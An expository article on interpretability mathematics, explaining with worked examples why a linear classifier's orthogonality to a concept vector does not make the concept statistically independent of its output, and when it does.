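# Does a linear classifier's orthogonality to a concept direction make the concept statistically unimportant?

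## The inference from orthogonality to unimportance

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers study how networks work internally, partly by relating these numbers to concepts such as stripes, a road or the sentiment of a film review. Much of their work treats a concept as a direction in the space of possible lists, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept (some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example), but it has given the field a convenient geometric vocabulary.

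Like a concept, a linear classifier has a direction, the one in which its score rises. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) set out to refute the seemingly natural inference that if this direction is at a right angle to a concept's direction, the classifier's output has nothing to do with the concept. Their paper, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, appeared at NeurIPS as *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*.

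A linear classifier's orthogonality to a concept direction therefore does not make the concept statistically unimportant. Orthogonality guarantees that the score stays the same when the representation moves along the concept's direction and nothing else changes. Whether the output varies with the concept across inputs depends on which features tend to occur together in the data, and the angle between the two vectors gives no information about that.

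### Representations, scores and concepts

The representation of an input is the list h = (h₁, …, h_d) of d numbers that the network computes for it. In practice d runs to hundreds or thousands. Such a list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

The dot product of (2, 1) and (3, −4) is 6 − 4 = 2. A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w and a constant b. It computes the score w·h + b for an input vector h and outputs "yes" when the score is above zero.

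A concept vector c is a second vector in the same space, chosen to represent a concept. Its inner product with the representation, c·h, is the concept score. Teneggi and Sulam interpret this score, after suitable scaling, as the amount of the concept in h. The score is computed from the network and can differ from a human label of whether the concept is present.

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, which for non-zero vectors means they are at a right angle. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle, a number between −1 and 1. These calculations use only the two vectors, without any data such as photographs or sentences.

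Statistical dependence, by contrast, is defined only relative to a population of inputs. Let H be the representation of an input drawn at random. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. If the covariance is zero, the quantities are uncorrelated, and neither helps predict the other with a linear rule. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing one quantity leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

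The classifier's score and the concept score are both functions of the same H, so dependence between the coordinates of H can make the two scores dependent, whatever the angle between w and c. Teneggi and Sulam proved that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality of w and c nor independence of the scores implies the other.

The inference is still in use. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, treats a cosine of zero as complete independence, writing that orthogonal vectors "share nothing; each varies entirely independently of the other". *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) treats near-zero cosines between classifier weights as confirming "structural independence". However, Levin also calculates that the inner product of two random directions in 768 dimensions has variance 1/768, or about 0.0013, so its typical size is below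 0.04. If near-orthogonality were enough to dismiss a concept, one could dismiss almost any concept whose vector was drawn at random.

### One hundred photographs

The inference fails in a small example. Suppose a network represents each photograph by two numbers. The first is 1 if the photograph shows wheels and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it shows a road and 0 if not. The classifier has weight vector w = (1, 0) and constant −½, so it outputs "yes" exactly when there are wheels. The concept is "road", with concept vector c = (0, 1). A collection of 100 photographs is divided as follows.

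| Content | Representation | Photographs | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and road | (1, 1) | 40 | yes |
| Wheels only | (1, 0) | 10 | yes |
| Road only | (0, 1) | 10 | no |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 40 | no |

The inner product is w·c = 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. Yet the classifier answers "yes" to 40 of the 50 photographs with a road (80%) and to 10 of the 50 without one (20%). Someone who saw only these answers could correctly guess whether a road was present in 80 of the 100 photographs. The covariance between the two coordinates is 0.15, because the product of their deviations from the mean is +0.25 for the 80 photographs in which wheels and road are both present or both absent, and −0.25 for the other 20.

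Changing the collection of photographs can change whether the classifier's output depends on the concept, even if both vectors stay the same. With 25 photographs of each kind, the classifier outputs "yes" for half the photographs with a road and half of those without, so its output is independent of the concept. With 50 photographs showing both things and 50 showing neither, the same classifier detects roads perfectly. The inner product is zero in every case, so it cannot determine whether the output depends on the concept.

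To be valid, the inference must account for how the representations are distributed in the population. *CausalAdv* (2021) proves that for normally distributed representations, orthogonality measured with the covariance matrix implies independence. This matrix lists the covariances between all pairs of coordinates.

### Three meanings of "important"

Part of the trouble is that "important" can refer to several different questions. In the original collection of photographs, one can therefore argue equally well that the road matters to the classifier and that it does not.

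Marginal importance is dependence between the classifier's output and the concept over a population, with nothing else held fixed. The road is marginally important, as the gap between 80% and 20% shows. Teneggi and Sulam call this global importance, and they define a concept as globally unimportant when the output and the concept score are independent.

Conditional importance is the dependence that remains once the other concepts are known. The classifier always outputs "yes" for photographs with wheels and "no" for those without, whether or not there is a road, so the road adds no information once the wheels are known. Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a dog classifier. Sticks often appear in pictures of dogs, so "stick" may be marginally important, but it may add no information about the prediction once "tail" and "paws" are known.

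This result does not follow from the zero inner product alone, because conditional importance also depends on which other concepts are on the list. If we replace "wheels" with a concept "traffic scene" with vector (1, 1), its score counts how many of the two things a photograph shows. A score of 1 means that the photograph has either wheels or a road, but not which. If we then learn that it has a road, we know that it has no wheels, so the classifier's answer must be "no". The road is now conditionally important, although neither w nor c has changed.

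When the output is a weighted sum of concept scores, β₁z₁ + … + β_m z_m, a concept is conditionally unimportant exactly when its coefficient β is zero, provided that the other concepts' scores do not already determine its score. With the concepts "wheels" and "road", the classifier's weights are 1×(1, 0) + 0×(0, 1), so the coefficient of "road" is 0. With "traffic scene" and "road", they are 1×(1, 1) − 1×(0, 1), so the coefficient of "road" is −1. The coefficient equals the inner product w·c when the concept vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, but otherwise the two can differ.

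Reliance is the change in the output when the representation moves along the concept vector and nothing else changes. Here the inner product does give the answer. Moving h by an amount t along c changes the score to

w·(h + tc) + b = (w·h + b) + t(w·c),

so the score shifts by t times w·c. If w·c = 0 it does not shift at all, for any starting point and any t, and no data are needed to know this. In the photographs, adding or removing a road takes (1, 0) to (1, 1) or back, and the score stays at ½. One of the best-known methods for testing concepts measures this same quantity. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines the "conceptual sensitivity" of a prediction as the rate at which the score changes when the representation moves along the concept vector. For a linear score that rate is w·c everywhere.

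Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, treat reliance on a concept as a question of whether the model's answer would change if the concept changed. They write that a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Moving h along c is a good stand-in for changing the concept only if changing the concept in the input moves the representation along c, as it does in the toy example. In a real network, removing the road from a photograph might also lower the number for wheels, because the network had used the road as evidence of a half-hidden car. The classifier's answer could then change even though w·c = 0.

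The same division had already come up for ordinary input features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a linear model to predict death within five years. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. They divided the credit for each prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game theory rule for sharing a joint gain among players. Body mass index received no credit when the calculation broke the correlations between features, since the model has no weight for it, but it did receive credit when the calculation preserved them, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can thus depend implicitly on a sensitive attribute that its makers deliberately excluded.

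They did not conclude that either calculation was wrong, and in two further experiments each did better at a different task. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants tried to lower the default risk that a model predicted for them by resetting their features to average values, starting with the most important. Following the ranking that broke the correlations lowered the predicted risk far more. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 out of 1,000 genes and tried to recover the 40. They recovered more with the ranking that preserved the correlations. An applicant needs to know what would change the model's score, and a zero inner product bears on that. It does not settle which quantities carry information about the outcome, which is what a biologist wants to know.

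### Where concept vectors come from

So far the vector for "road" has been given. In practice researchers have to construct it, and they do so in several ways.

The most common way to obtain a concept vector is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that detects the concept from the network's representations. The researcher records the representations of inputs with and without the concept and fits a classifier to separate them. The classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary, becomes the concept vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes this procedure and a simpler one, the difference of means, which subtracts the average representation of inputs without the concept from the average of those with it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of locating concepts, also lists the two as separate methods. With models such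 as CLIP, which encode images and text into a shared space, the researcher can instead pass the concept's name through the text encoder and use the output as the concept vector, without labelling any images.

These routes can lead to different vectors, even for the same classifier, concept and photographs. A probe for "road" needs only the second coordinate, so its weights point along (0, 1), which is orthogonal to w. The average representation is (0.8, 1) with a road and (0.2, 0) without, so the difference of means is (0.6, 1), whose inner product with w is 0.6. This inner product is nonzero because the difference of means, unlike the probe, picks up the wheels that tend to accompany a road. It equals the gap between 80% and 20%, since the inner product of w with a difference of means is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

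Even whether orthogonality rules out reliance on a concept can depend on which vector is used as the concept direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to h when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which reads the feature back out. The paper uses the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. Suppose their representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" then recover each feature perfectly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector. A classifier with weights (1, 0) is orthogonal to the probe vector for "happy", yet making a text happier by one unit adds (1, 1) to h and raises the score by 1. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation vector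 and its own probe vector can even be almost orthogonal, though not if both have length close to one.

A probe may also give weight to a coordinate only because it helps cancel noise in another. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between the weight vectors was 0.82 for one language model and 0.84 for another, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that concept vectors taken from classifier weights can produce arbitrary sensitivity scores in image networks.

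A probe's accuracy also doesn't guarantee that its weights represent the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the representations of an image classifier. For each object, they then trained a second probe on no images of it, using as positive examples only images that the first probe had mistaken for the object. The second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for the same object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". A vector labelled "horse" may therefore represent in large part whatever tends to surround horses in photographs, and an inner product with it, zero or not, measures alignment with that mixture of horses and surroundings.

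## Points spread evenly over a sphere

In the collection of 100 photographs, the classifier's answer depended on the road because wheels and roads tended to occur together, which made the two scores correlated. But even when the vectors are orthogonal and the scores are uncorrelated, the concept can still be statistically important. In the example Teneggi and Sulam use to prove their lemma, the scores are uncorrelated but still dependent.

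The lemma is that, in three or more dimensions, neither w·c = 0 nor independence of the scores implies the other. The proof consists of two constructed populations, one as a counterexample to each implication. In both, the vectors w, c and H have length 1.

### Orthogonal vectors with dependent scores

Suppose H is equally likely to lie anywhere on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. Let w point along the first coordinate axis and c along the second. In three dimensions, w = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0), so w·c = 0. The classifier's score is then the first coordinate, H₁, plus a constant that doesn't affect dependence, and the concept score is the second coordinate, H₂.

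These scores are uncorrelated because the sphere is symmetric. Reversing the sign of H₂ maps the sphere onto itself, so every point has an equally likely counterpart with the same H₁ and the opposite H₂. The products H₁H₂ therefore cancel in pairs and average to zero. Each coordinate also averages to zero, so the covariance is zero.

The scores are nevertheless dependent, because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1:

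H₁² + H₂² + H₃² = 1, and therefore H₁² + H₂² ≤ 1.

If H₁ = 0.9, then H₂² is at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so H₂ must lie within ±0.436. If H₁ = 0, H₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. H₂ falls outside ±0.436 for 56% of all points on the sphere, 71% of points with H₁ = 0, and no points with H₁ = 0.9.

Teneggi and Sulam argue this step differently. They note that each coordinate equals the square root of 1 minus the squares of all the others, and conclude that any two coordinates are dependent. The conclusion is right, but the argument needs another step. The formula gives only a coordinate's size, not its sign, and a quantity can be a function of several others together while being independent of each one separately. For example, if two fair coin tosses are recorded as +1 or −1 and multiplied, any two of the three numbers determine the third, yet every pair is independent. The dependence between two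 coordinates follows from the inequality H₁² + H₂² ≤ 1, which holds in any number of dimensions. Each coordinate has some chance of exceeding 0.8, but both can't exceed it at once, because 0.64 + 0.64 is more than 1.

In three dimensions one can describe the dependence completely. A result that goes back to Archimedes says that the area of a band around a sphere is proportional to its height, so each coordinate by itself is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Perlman and Wellner (2010), in *Squaring the Circle and Cubing the Sphere*, derive the joint density of two coordinates x and y, which is

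1 / (2π√(1 − x² − y²))

inside the unit circle and zero outside it. If the coordinates were independent, the density would be ¼ everywhere in the square from −1 to 1. Instead the corners of that square, 21% of its area, are empty, and points crowd towards the edge of the circle. H₁² + H₂² lies between 0.595 and 1 for 64% of points, compared with 32% under independence. No other event defined by the two scores shows a larger gap.

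Common statistics can miss a dependence of this kind. The web article *Distribution of coordinates on a sphere* simulates 10,000 points in three dimensions and finds correlations of −0.0023, 0.0047 and −0.0177 for the three pairs of coordinates, about what independent coordinates would produce. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations did not detect the dependence either, because they measure whether one quantity tends to rise with the other, and the symmetry of the sphere rules out any such tendency. Distance correlation, which is zero only for independent quantities, was about 0.11 for each pair.

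The dependence is between the sizes of the scores, not their signs, so it may or may not affect the classifier's yes-or-no answer. If the constant is zero, the classifier outputs "yes" when H₁ is positive, which is true of half the points at every value of H₂, so the answer is independent of the concept score. If the constant is −0.9, the classifier outputs "yes" for only 5% of points, all of which have a concept score within ±0.436. In this example, changing the constant changes the concept's importance to the answer, even though both vectors and the population stay the same.

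### The same example in 768 dimensions

Teneggi and Sulam work with embeddings (representations) from image models such as CLIP ViT-L/14, where d = 768 instead of 3. With that many dimensions, the scores in the sphere example are still dependent, but only slightly.

The correlation between the squared scores measures the effect well, because the squares are what the length constraint ties together. Its value follows from the constraint alone. The sum H₁² + … + H_d² always equals 1, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances of its terms plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different terms. By symmetry all d variances equal some number v, and all d(d − 1) covariances equal some number k. Hence

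d·v + d(d − 1)·k = 0,

which gives a correlation of k/v = −1/(d − 1). The squares also average 1/d, so the typical size of a score is 1/√d. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of points one would need for the measured correlation to reach twice its standard error.

| Dimensions d | Typical size of a score | Correlation of squared scores | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.5 | 16 |
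| 10 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 324 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.010 | 39,000 |
| 768 | 0.036 | −0.0013 | 2.4 million |

A score of 0.9 made the dependence plain in three dimensions, but it practically never occurs in 768. Spruill (2007), in *Asymptotic Distribution of Coordinates on High Dimensional Spheres*, gives the density of a single coordinate s as a constant times (1 − s²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2. For d = 3 the power is zero and the density is flat, which matches Archimedes' result. For d = 768 the power is 382.5, and the chance of a score beyond ±0.9 is below 10⁻²⁷⁰. A more realistic high score is 0.1, nearly three times the typical size. It limits the other score to between −0.995 and 0.995, which rules out no value one would ever observe, and reduces that score's standard deviation from 0.0361 to 0.0359.

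The usual way to draw a random point on the sphere shows why. It takes d independent normally distributed numbers and divides each by the length of the vector they form. Only this shared divisor makes the results dependent. In three dimensions, the standard deviation of the length is 42% of its mean. In 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is only 2.6% of the mean, so dividing by the length is close to dividing by a constant, which would leave the numbers independent.

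*Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) proves a bound on how far the two scores, after rescaling, can be from two independent normal variables. For two coordinates in 768 dimensions, the probability of any event defined by the scores differs by at most 0.13 percentage points from its probability for the normal variables. A 1987 bound by Diaconis and Freedman gives 0.66 percentage points.

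If real embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, treating orthogonality as independence would cause an error too small to matter in almost any application. This is a fair objection to the example but not to the lemma, which is only that orthogonality does not guarantee independence. The example is also about as favorable to the inference as a population on the sphere can be. All coordinates have the same variance and none are correlated, so the covariance of any two scores is w·c/d, and orthogonal vectors always give uncorrelated scores. Two correlated, normally distributed coordinates are enough to produce a much larger failure.

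CLIP embeddings are not spread evenly over the sphere on which training places them. Researchers have often read the training objective as favouring uniform coverage, but *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) collects evidence from several earlier studies that the embeddings are distributed quite differently. Images and texts occupy separate regions. Within these regions, embeddings concentrate around dominant visual patterns, such as large foreground objects or features that frequently occur together, and rare concepts get little coverage.

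*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) examines the embeddings before the final step that scales them to length 1. For both images and texts, they lie in a thin ellipsoidal shell centred well away from the origin. Some coordinates vary far more than others, and strong correlations between coordinates tilt the ellipsoid relative to the axes. Scores along two coordinate axes can therefore be correlated even though the axes are orthogonal. This correlation does not come from the length constraint, so the formula −1/(d − 1) does not measure it, and the formula's tiny value for 768 dimensions is not evidence that the scores are nearly uncorrelated.

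### Independent scores from vectors that are not orthogonal

The other half of the lemma requires a population in which the classifier's score and the concept score are independent even though w·c is not zero. On an evenly covered sphere, the correlation between the scores equals w·c when both vectors have length 1, so the scores would not be independent. Teneggi and Sulam instead build H so that the two scores come from separate random choices.

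Let η stand for the non-zero value of w·c. The construction uses pairs of unit vectors, h⁺ and h⁻, whose concept scores are opposite and whose classifier scores are the same:

c·h⁺ = η, c·h⁻ = −η, and w·h⁺ = w·h⁻.

We draw such a pair at random and toss a fair coin, setting H to h⁺ for heads and h⁻ for tails. The coin alone determines the concept score. The classifier's score depends only on the pair, because both members have the same one. Since we draw the pair independently of the coin, the two scores are independent.

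For a numerical case, take c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so that η = 0.6. Two pairs are enough, one with a classifier score of 0.2 and one with −0.2. Choosing between the pairs with equal probability and then tossing the coin makes H equal to each of these four vectors a quarter of the time:

| H (rounded) | Concept score c·H | Classifier score w·H |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.775) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
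| (−0.6, 0.7, 0.387) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, −0.7, 0.387) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0.2, 0.775) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The classifier's score is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, whatever the concept score. The concept therefore has no marginal importance, even though the cosine between the classifier's weight vector and the concept direction is 0.6.

The classifier still relies on the concept in this population, since moving H by t along c changes its score by 0.6t. The independence comes from a cancellation. When the concept score is 0.6, the first coordinate adds 0.36 to the classifier's score. The second coordinate averages −0.45 for vectors with that concept score, so it subtracts 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 on average. When the concept score is −0.6, both contributions change sign and still cancel.

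Suitable pairs exist only if η² is at most ½. A unit vector with concept score η can have any classifier score from 2η² − 1 to 1, and one with concept score −η can have any from −1 to 1 − 2η². If η² is larger, these ranges do not overlap. For η = 0.6, they overlap from −0.28 to 0.28. At η = √½, about 0.71, they share only the value 0, so the classifier's score is constant and only trivially independent of the concept score. This limit arises because Teneggi and Sulam use the same number for w·c and for the size of the concept score. With concept scores close enough to zero, a similar construction works for any w and c that do not lie along the same line.

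The requirement of at least three dimensions is harder to avoid when H must have length 1. In two dimensions the unit sphere is a circle, and at most two points on it have a given concept score x. They are mirror images across the line through c, and their classifier scores add up to 2x(w·c). If the concept and classifier scores are independent, the possible classifier scores must be the same for every x. If H can take both points for a given x, the sum of their classifier scores must therefore also be the same for every x, so x cannot vary unless w·c = 0. If H can take only one of the points, the classifier score must be constant. So unless w·c = 0, one of the two scores is constant. Teneggi and Sulam state that no suitable pairs exist in two dimensions, which overlooks the trivial case η = √½.

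Orthogonality without independence has no such restriction. On the unit circle, H₁² + H₂² = 1, so the squared scores have a correlation of −1, the strongest possible.

Without the length requirement, two dimensions are also enough for independent scores. Let w = (1, 0) and c = (1, 1), so that w·c = 1, and let H be (1, 0), (1, −2), (−1, 2) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The classifier's scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the concept scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1. All four combinations are equally likely, so the scores are independent. Scaling c to length 1 would only multiply the concept scores by a constant. The vectors H have lengths 1 and √5, and multiplying them all by the same constant can't make those lengths equal, but adding a third coordinate can. Multiplying the four vectors by 0.4 brings the longest down to 0.89, so each can then be given a third coordinate that makes its length 1.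 If w and c have a zero in that position, the new coordinate adds nothing to either score.

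## Gaussian representations and the conditions under which the inference holds

Scores along two orthogonal vectors are uncorrelated when the representations are spread uniformly over a sphere, but most populations lack that symmetry. In general, the covariance of the two scores depends on the representations' covariance matrix Σ as well as on the two vectors. If the representations are Gaussian, the scores are independent exactly when their covariance is zero.

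### The covariance of two scores

Let μ be the mean of H, and let Σᵢⱼ be the entry of Σ in row i and column j, the covariance of coordinates i and j. The classifier's score deviates from its mean by w·(H − μ), because the constant b cancels, and the concept score deviates from its mean by c·(H − μ). Multiplying out the two deviations gives one term for each pair of coordinates. Averaging over the population turns each term into wᵢΣᵢⱼcⱼ, and the sum of all these terms is

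Cov(w·H, c·H) = wᵀΣc.

The right-hand side is the inner product of w and the vector Σc. The plain inner product w·c keeps only the terms with i = j and gives each a weight of 1. It omits the terms that link a coordinate used by the classifier to a different coordinate used by the concept. In the original collection of 100 photographs, the matrix Σ has 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere. With w = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the only nonzero term on the right-hand side is the covariance of wheels and road, 0.15.

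Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives their correlation:

ρ = wᵀΣc / √(wᵀΣw × cᵀΣc).

These formulas hold for any population with finite variances. Normality matters for the step from zero correlation to independence. A random vector is jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of its coordinates has a normal distribution, and any two scores computed from such a vector are jointly Gaussian too. If we shift and scale them to have mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density at (x, y) is proportional to

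exp(−(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (2(1 − ρ²))).

When ρ = 0, the term containing xy vanishes and the density becomes a function of x times a function of y, so the scores are independent.

Two scores that are each normal and have zero covariance can still be dependent if they are not jointly Gaussian. For example, X could be normal with mean zero, and Y could equal X when a fair coin lands heads and −X when it lands tails. Both are normal and their covariance is zero, but they always have the same absolute value. They are not jointly Gaussian, since X + Y is zero half the time.

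In the Gaussian case, unlike on the sphere, the classifier's constant also has no effect on whether the yes-or-no answer depends on the concept. For standardised Gaussian scores with correlation ρ, the classifier's score averages ρx when the concept score is x, with the same spread around that average for every x. Unless ρ is zero, the chance of a "yes" therefore rises or falls steadily with x, whatever the constant.

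### Two correlated coordinates

Suppose H has two jointly Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Let the concept vector be c = (1, 0), so the concept score is H₁.

A classifier with w = (0, 1) is orthogonal to c, and its score H₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with the concept score. For inputs with a concept score of 1, the classifier's score averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Two jointly Gaussian scores with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 79.5% here. With a constant of zero, the classifier outputs "yes" for 79.5% of inputs with a positive concept score and 20.5% of the rest, a gap almost the same as in the photographs.

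Now take w = (−0.8, 1). Its inner product with c is −0.8 and its length is √1.64, so its cosine with c is about −0.62. But Σc = (1, 0.8), so wᵀΣc = −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 and the scores are independent. The classifier computes H₂ − 0.8H₁, which is H₂ minus its best prediction given H₁.

| Weight vector w | Cosine with c | Change in score per unit moved along c | Correlation with the concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
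| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (−0.4, 1) | −0.37 | −0.4 | 0.55 |
| (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | −0.8 | 0 |

In this population, the concept's marginal importance falls as the classifier's reliance on it rises. The first classifier does not rely on the concept but has the highest correlation with it, while the last relies on it most and is independent of it. Moving a representation along c lowers the middle classifier's score, even though inputs with more of the concept tend to score higher. Teneggi and Sulam built a separate population for each half of their lemma, but a single two-dimensional Gaussian population is enough for both.

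### When orthogonal scores are uncorrelated

The covariance is the inner product of w with Σc, so the classifier's score is uncorrelated with the concept score exactly when w is orthogonal to Σc. In the example, c and Σc are 39° apart, so a weight vector orthogonal to one can be far from orthogonal to the other.

For a fixed c, every w orthogonal to c gives an uncorrelated score exactly when c is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σc = λc for some eigenvalue λ. The "if" direction holds because wᵀΣc = λ(w·c), which is zero whenever w·c is zero.

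For the converse, suppose every weight vector orthogonal to c gives an uncorrelated score. We can write Σc as a multiple of c plus a remainder r orthogonal to c. Taking r as the weight vector, the covariance rᵀΣc must be zero. But rᵀΣc equals r·r, the squared length of r, because r is orthogonal to the other part of Σc. Hence r = 0, and Σc is a multiple of c.

The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions found by principal component analysis, and the eigenvalue of a unit eigenvector is the variance of H along it. The example has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. If the concept vector were (1, 1), the only classifier direction orthogonal to it would be (1, −1), and the two scores would be independent. But when the d eigenvalues are all different, there are only d such directions in the whole space, and a vector trained to detect stripes has no particular reason to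 lie along one of them. (Another way out is to choose a different concept vector for the same population, a method that comes from the analysis of brain recordings.)

The inference from "orthogonal" to "uncorrelated" holds for every pair of vectors if and only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Write eᵢ for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the inference holds for every pair, then Hᵢ and Hⱼ have zero covariance whenever i ≠ j, because eᵢ and eⱼ are orthogonal. The vectors eᵢ + eⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ are also orthogonal, and the covariance of their scores is the variance of Hᵢ minus that of Hⱼ, so the variances must be equal. Conversely, if Σ is σ² times the identity, then wᵀΣc = σ²(w·c), which is zero whenever w and c are orthogonal.

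Such a population is isotropic, meaning its variance is the same in every direction. Whitening, a linear change of coordinates, can make any population with an invertible Σ isotropic, but it also changes the angles between vectors.

### When orthogonal scores are independent

For a Gaussian population, the conditions just given also guarantee independence. Without normality they do not, and the shortfall can be much larger than on a high-dimensional sphere. Let H₁ and H₂ be the two coin tosses mentioned earlier, each +1 or −1, and H₃ their product. All three coordinates have variance 1 and all covariances are zero, so Σ is the identity. Take c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 1), which are orthogonal. The classifier's score is

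H₂ + H₃ = H₂(1 + H₁),

which is always 0 when the concept score is −1, and either 2 or −2 when it is 1. With a constant of −1, the classifier answers "yes" to half the inputs with a concept score of 1 and to none of the others.

A stronger condition rules such cases out. Let c have length 1, and split the representation into its component along c and the rest:

H = (c·H)c + R.

If w is orthogonal to c, the part of H along c contributes nothing to the classifier's score, so the score is w·R plus a constant. If c·H is also independent of R, it is independent of every orthogonal classifier's score and of every yes-or-no answer based on one. This holds whatever the distributions of c·H and R. The independence condition fails in the coin example, where R consists of H₂ and H₃, which together determine H₁.

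This condition is also necessary for the inference to hold for every w orthogonal to c. The characteristic function, which is the average of exp(i(s(c·H) + w·R)) over the population for every number s and every w orthogonal to c, determines the joint distribution of c·H and R. If c·H is independent of each w·R, each of these averages is a product of one factor for c·H and one for R, so c·H is independent of R as a whole. Checking a few classifiers is not enough. In the coin example, the classifiers (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give scores independent of the concept, but their sum, (0, 1, 1), gives a score that is not.

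Only a Gaussian distribution can make the projections onto every pair of orthogonal directions independent. Any two coordinates Hᵢ and Hⱼ must be independent because their axes are orthogonal, and Hᵢ + Hⱼ must be independent of Hᵢ − Hⱼ for the same reason. Mark Kac and Sergei Bernstein each proved that if two independent variables have an independent sum and difference, both variables must be normally distributed.

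With smooth, positive densities the proof takes a few lines. Let p and q be the logarithms of the densities of two independent quantities x and y, and let a and b be those of their sum and difference. Up to a constant,

p(x) + q(y) = a(x + y) + b(x − y).

Differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y makes the left side zero, since neither term contains both variables, and turns the right side into a″(x + y) − b″(x − y). Because x + y and x − y can vary separately, a″ and b″ can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. All four logarithms are then quadratic, so the densities are normal.

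Since the variances must also be equal, H has to be an isotropic Gaussian, with any mean. James Clerk Maxwell's earlier characterisation of the normal distribution gives the same result for distributions that are unchanged by any rotation, since only the Gaussian among them has independent coordinates. The uniform distribution on a sphere is also unchanged by any rotation but is not Gaussian, so the inference must fail there.

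Georges Darmois and Vladimir Skitovich strengthened the result in 1953. If the coordinates of H are independent and even one pair of weight vectors without zero entries gives independent scores, every coordinate must be normal. A common idealised picture has a network storing many unrelated features along perpendicular axes. Each feature is either present or absent, so the coordinates are not normal, and the inference fails for vectors that mix features. The collection with 25 photographs of each kind fits that picture, and there the classifier for wheels was independent of the road. But suppose w = (1, 1), which counts how many of the two things a photograph shows, and c = (1, −1), which subtracts road from wheels. These vectors are orthogonal and their scores are uncorrelated, yet a count of 1 always comes with a difference of 1 or −1, and any other count comes with a difference of 0.

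Trained networks also contain dependence that covariances between scores and concepts do not measure. Fel and colleagues found that erasing a concept from an image model's representations, either by projection or with LEACE, which removes linearly readable information, can leave information about the concept in the representations' covariance. A quadratic classifier, which can use products of coordinates, recovered that information.

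### How large the correlation can be

Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. Wielandt's inequality states that the scores of two orthogonal vectors can have a correlation of at most

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

in absolute value. *Prior elicitation for Bayesian estimation of single-subject connectivity networks*, a 2026 paper on correlations between brain regions in rats, gives a short proof for coordinate axes, which works just as well for any orthogonal pair. Scale w and c so that both scores have variance 1, and reverse w if necessary so that their correlation r is not negative. The score of w + c then has variance 2(1 + r), and that of w − c has variance 2(1 − r). Because w and c are orthogonal, w + c and w − c have the same length. The variance of any score lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue times the squared length of its vector. The ratio of these two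 variances, (1 + r)/(1 − r), can therefore be at most κ, and solving for r gives the bound.

In the two-dimensional example, κ is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the bound is 8/10, which equals the correlation found there. Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, describe all the cases in which the correlation reaches the bound. For vectors of length 1 with a positive correlation, the sum must lie in a direction of largest variance and the difference in a direction of smallest variance. The example is a worst case for its Σ because (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this condition, with sum (1, 1) and difference (1, −1).

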